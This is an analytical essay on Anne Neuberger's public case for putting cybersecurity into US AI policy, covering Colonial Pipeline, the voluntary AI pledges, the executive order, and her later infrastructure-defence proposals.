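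A test of this kind can catch a dangerous model that used little computing power, which the 10^26 threshold could not. But it could miss a model that is poor at hacking and still gives useful advice on growing a pathogen. The tests are also difficult to design. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries by Ferren and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen warns that a model may look unremarkable in isolation and become a potent cyber tool once someone connects it to other software. He argues that if the definition is too narrow, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too broad, the government will run out of qualified reviewers.

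Ferren expects the leading American labs to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. He is less hopeful about the order's plan for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Finding flaws is often the easy part, he writes, and water plants and school districts struggle to install the fixes. The 2023 pilots had the same problem, though federal agencies at least controlled the systems they were trying to repair.

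## Why did Neuberger say security belonged in AI policy?

Neuberger gave four main reasons for putting security in AI policy: attackers could already use AI, security is much harder to add later, people need to trust AI before they will use it, and AI can help defenders too. She drew heavily on her experience in cybersecurity. In her view, the country had connected its hospitals, power stations and water systems without thinking enough about who might attack them. She spoke for the administration until January 2025, so her public statements from that time may not always match her private views.

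### Her four reasons

In June 2023 CyberScoop asked Neuberger which security risks needed attention in the short term. She named malware, more precise deepfakes, spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to the recipient) and biological weapons. She worried that AI would make cyberattacks faster and more effective, and disinformation more precise. A fake photo of an explosion at the Pentagon had recently spread online, and she thought the local fire department's quick response had been key, because a formally coordinated statement would take too long. She did not explain how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

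The interview took place a few days after the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When asked whether she agreed, Neuberger talked about AI's risks and benefits in general. When asked again, she said that the technology "has elements that we don't understand". She accepted that she was not "generally a doomer", but said that AI's risks were new and major. She neither endorsed nor dismissed the idea of extinction, and her case for security didn't depend on it, since someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still worry about malware. A month later, companies promised to test for self-replication, which her list had left out, so the list explains only some of what the White House asked for.

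She hinted at worse threats that October, shortly before Biden signed the executive order. In *Countering the Ransomware Threat With Anne Neuberger*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations event, she said that specific scenarios for using AI in cyber weapons "keep me up at night". She would not describe them, so the public cannot judge how likely they were.

Neuberger also argued that security should come early. In April 2024, she said the order tackled AI's risks at the start because adding security, safety and trust afterwards is "far harder", according to *Biden National Security Official Discusses AI and Cybersecurity at Harvard Law School* by Nakoulima, Olmos and Yoon. This is the idea behind "secure by design", the practice of building security into a product from the beginning.

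Infrastructure is her best example. In Route Fifty's *‘I do not have confidence’ that US infrastructure is cyber-secure*, from June 2025, she blamed American infrastructure's weak cybersecurity partly on old technology and on systems not designed for the internet. Equipment that controls physical operations often stays in service for more than 20 years, and some of it can't take a software update without risking an outage, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026), a report on a plan she published after leaving government. An operator that builds an insecure AI system into such equipment may have to live with the flaw for decades.

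The argument is weaker for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it for every user at once. It is strong for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't patch other people's copies. Neuberger doesn't seem to have drawn these distinctions in public.

Neuberger linked security to the spread of AI mainly through trust. At a US Chamber of Commerce discussion in September 2023, she said that AI models had to be safe before people used them, and that the public had to trust them because "that trust is critical to their use" (Nextgov's *White House official tees up AI executive order*). That November, she told VOA that the country had to manage AI's perils to get its benefits. She later traced her concern with trust to her time at the NSA. In The Record's *Anne Neuberger on AI*, an early 2025 interview, she said that technology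 had moved far faster than policy, law and openness about how the government used it. When Snowden's leaks revealed this, the government lost the trust of many Americans and fell out with technology companies, all of which she thought was avoidable.

She offered little evidence that security would make people more willing to use AI. The closest was a Carnegie Mellon University study she cited to CFR while explaining the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary government label for products such as baby monitors. The study found that people would pay up to 20% more for secure devices, but she said companies had told her that customers wanted faster and more innovative products instead. People may tell a researcher they value security and still buy the cheaper monitor, and the same could easily be true of AI.

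Her last reason was that AI could improve cybersecurity. She told the Chamber of Commerce that developers could train AI to write more secure code, and that AI could help patch flaws quickly. At CFR a month later, she added that AI might spot unusual activity during an attack and review code before release. She said that secure code is hard to write, and that her daughter had just finished a computer science degree with less teaching on cybersecurity than Neuberger had hoped.

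In early 2025 Neuberger went further and told The Record that AI could make a bigger difference to defenders than to attackers, because attack is currently so much easier than defence. Her claim is plausible on the condition she added, that defenders adopt AI quickly. The current imbalance alone doesn't support it, because an attacker may need only one flaw while a defender has to find and fix many, and a tool that finds flaws helps whoever acts first. The claim also applies only to software that its owners can update, which excludes much of the country's infrastructure.

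Neuberger's public case was mostly about what people might do with AI, and much less about how developers should guard it. None of the reasons above concerns the theft of a model. She doesn't seem to have said anything in public about protecting model weights or rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, though companies pledged to do both. She came closest to discussing the protection of weights when she described the government's briefings for AI firms and the discussions of insider threats that followed. RAND, a research organisation, thanked her among the experts whose insights contributed to its report on securing model weights, but its acknowledgements don't explain what she contributed. In *NSC’s Neuberger on mitigating cyberattacks*, an interview with The Record from early 2024, she also mentioned that attackers can "poison" AI models, which usually means corrupting their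 training data.

### What she learned from Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 criminals based in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and the largest fuel pipeline in the United States was shut down for six days. Neuberger told the Council on Foreign Relations that Biden asked what cybersecurity rules the company had to follow. She said "there were none" because the government had relied on voluntary partnerships with industry. She concluded that companies running major infrastructure needed minimum security requirements.

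The White House asked regulators that already had power over safety to apply it to cybersecurity. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could set requirements for pipelines, railways, airports and airlines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for water, and health officials were working on hospitals through the safety standards of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Neuberger summed up the reasoning as "cybersecurity is safety". As an example of a minimum practice, she told The Record that a pipeline company should separate its office network from the one that controls the flow of gas, so that someone who breaks into an employee's email can't cut off the gas.

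Neuberger still wanted some voluntary efforts. She described two models within the Department of Homeland Security. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises companies, while regulators such as TSA and the Coast Guard set rules. She wanted the regulators to make sure companies acted on CISA's advice.

The approach worked best where the law was clearest. As she left office, Neuberger told Axios that all American pipelines met the baseline requirements introduced after the Colonial attack, and that 70% of railways and 60% of airports met their own newer rules. For water, she said that a court had struck down the EPA's requirements, and the administration had to ask Congress for more authority. The compliance figures are her own, and a system can meet a baseline without being secure. Less than five months later, she told an AI conference that she had no confidence that any part of American infrastructure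 could withstand a cyberattack. Together, the statements suggest that the rules improved security from a very low starting point.

### How she applied the lesson to AI

At the CFR event, an audience member asked what AI policy could learn from cybersecurity. Neuberger first said that the country had rolled out digital systems without adequately considering the risks, and that AI needed controls before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Those controls included red-teaming, keeping a human in the loop, understanding the training data and being able to explain what a system does. She also said the government had not put enough requirements on companies that build technology. Finally, she discussed agreements between governments on the use of cyber weapons, and thought the important question was whether anyone could enforce them.

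She saw the executive order's work on critical infrastructure as a way to apply this. When The Record asked her in early 2024 what success would look like for the government's role in AI, she brought up the order's infrastructure risk assessments. Her example was a water plant that uses AI to adjust chlorine levels. Agencies would work out how much risk the AI added, and the government would then decide whether more regulation or training was necessary.

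By then the first assessments had come back. Some agencies had studied their sectors in depth, but others reported that their sectors hardly used AI yet. Small, innovative firms had adopted it first in some sectors, while the leaders in others, such as financial services, were larger firms that had the resources to think about training models and controlling risk. Neuberger said officials were still working out whether companies had adopted AI faster than she expected.

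Section 4.3 was weaker than the pre-deployment checks she described at CFR. It required agencies to study risks across each sector, so the water plant could put AI in charge of its chlorine without an outside check first. A compulsory check would have required the administration to make security guidelines mandatory, a later step it never completed. Her account in The Record is closer to the text of the order, because she described a study that might lead to regulation. The assessments were still useful, especially in sectors with little AI, where the government had a chance to write rules before operators came to depend on the technology.

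### If voluntary security had failed, why accept voluntary pledges?

Neuberger thought that voluntary partnerships had left Colonial Pipeline without any cybersecurity requirements, yet she supported AI pledges that nobody was responsible for enforcing. She doesn't seem to have addressed this tension directly, but three of her points bear on it.

One reason was urgency. In June 2023 CyberScoop asked Neuberger whether arms control might offer a model for AI, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for an international agency like the one for atomic energy. "There's a time sequence here," she replied, and said that the administration wanted to focus on current threats. Urgency is a good reason to start with pledges, which companies agreed to within three months of the chief executives' meeting, but it doesn't justify leaving them vague.

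Neuberger also said in that interview that the government should work closely with AI companies because they knew their systems best and could put protections in place. Pipeline companies presumably know their pipelines best too, and she still wanted rules for them. TSA, however, had some experience of pipelines, while in 2023 no regulator had much experience of the leading AI models. Her argument therefore supports consulting the companies and building up the government's expertise, but it doesn't show that companies will spend enough on security without being required to.

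Her best answer was about the law. In September 2023 she called the coming executive order a "bridge to regulation" that would go as far as existing law allowed, according to Nextgov. A month later she told CFR that the voluntary pledges were also likely a bridge to whatever Congress decided about regulation. The White House had succeeded with pipelines by asking an existing regulator to use its safety powers, but no agency had similar authority over the security of AI developers.

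Neuberger favored different approaches for different products. She supported a voluntary label for baby monitors, and she wanted the government to use its own purchases to influence the software industry. After the Colonial attack, Biden ordered agencies to require proof that the critical software they bought met a government security standard, but it took more than two years for this to become a formal requirement. She objected mainly to relying on voluntary security for systems whose failure would harm the public. At CFR she put AI closer to those systems than to baby monitors, saying that companies building "critical tech" have a responsibility for how they build and maintain it.

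The legal answer convincingly explains why the White House began with pledges in 2023, but it doesn't make them adequate by Neuberger's own standards. At CFR she described the pledges as a way to "hold companies accountable", but they had no penalties or independent checks, and she told the same audience that agreements between countries needed a way to detect and punish violations. As a bridge to regulation, the pledges also depended on Congress passing a law, and it had not passed one on the security of leading AI models when Trump revoked the order.

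### Her views after leaving office

At the Munich Security Conference in early 2025, Neuberger told The Record that officials often deliberated too long over new policies while countries and criminals put new technology to use. She preferred to try something good enough, explain it openly and review it later. The 2023 pledges fit her advice to try something good enough, but they had no set date for a review.

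That June she proposed using AI to find and fix flaws in the most important infrastructure, partly by testing a "digital twin", or software copy, of a real system. She made the proposal before she began advising the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), so the firm can't be the source of the idea. But a16z invests in AI and now has a financial interest in some of the policies she supports.

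She was still warning about AI's dangers in February 2026, when she said in an interview with The Week, *The India stack is a real strength in AI*, that AI would probably increase the speed and scale of cyberattacks and that countries needed to keep their regulations up to date. She also expected cyber defence to pit machines against each other, too fast for people to make each decision. In 2023 she had listed a human in the loop among the controls for risky uses of AI. She still supported one for military systems, so her position now seems to depend on the task and how quickly the system has to act.

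Her account of the executive order changed more noticeably. Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026) reported that she implied she had not been fully on board with the order because it focused on AI's risks and effectively left out its benefits. In office, she had called it "game-changing" in November 2023, and told The Record a few months later that it included steps to encourage the use of AI, for instance in education. At Harvard that April, she said that the European Union was very focused on risks, while the Biden administration wanted Americans to use AI and lead in innovation.

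Neuberger may have had doubts in 2023 and kept them to herself, as officials usually do when they speak for a president, or her view may have shifted after she left. She also had a reason to distance herself from the order, since Axios described it as the apparent breaking point between a16z's founders and Biden. Ben Horowitz, one of the founders, played down her part in the order. Axios paraphrased her criticism without quoting it, so her words may have been milder than its report suggests.

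Neuberger's statement on joining a16z, *Technology Is Security for America and Her Allies*, is mostly about getting allies to adopt American technology. She lists fragmented regulation among the obstacles for American companies abroad, and says nothing about what AI developers should do to secure their models. In *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' summary of a 2026 podcast, she still argues that government and industry have to manage AI's risks together.

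Since then most of her proposals have concerned infrastructure. Neuberger (2026), in *Introducing Securing America’s Infrastructure Foundation*, announced a nonprofit that will give small cities, school districts and rural hospitals free security software, training and help after attacks. She will run it at first as a volunteer. It begins with two small cities and $25 million from a16z's founding partners, and aims to reach five to ten "anchor cities" over five years. The foundation will send experts to install defences and stay until the recipients can use them. Small public bodies often lack the staff to act on what a tool finds, so this addresses a weakness in her case for AI-based defence, but only for a tiny part of the country.

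In November 2026 she published a much broader plan for power, banking, water, communications and hospitals. According to EconoTimes, she argued that existing rules measure compliance instead of how quickly companies contain threats. Chief executives would have to commit to taking control systems off the open internet and showing that essential operations could run manually for 72 hours. The White House would set national targets, companies would submit monthly figures through industry groups, and their boards would attest to progress. Regulators would accept those attestations in place of duplicate audits. She also raised the possibility of temporary liability protection, because firms could be sued over weaknesses they discover.

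Neuberger was interested in results before she took her new job. In early 2024 she was asking how quickly a hospital could recover from ransomware, and whether a disrupted pipeline could be running again within four hours. Requiring companies to meet a recovery target may well be more useful than checking whether they have filled in the right forms. After Colonial Pipeline, Neuberger wanted regulators to set minimum requirements and hold companies to them. The larger change in the 2026 plan is that regulators would rely more on what a company's own board told them, so the plan's success would depend heavily on whether boards were willing to report bad news.
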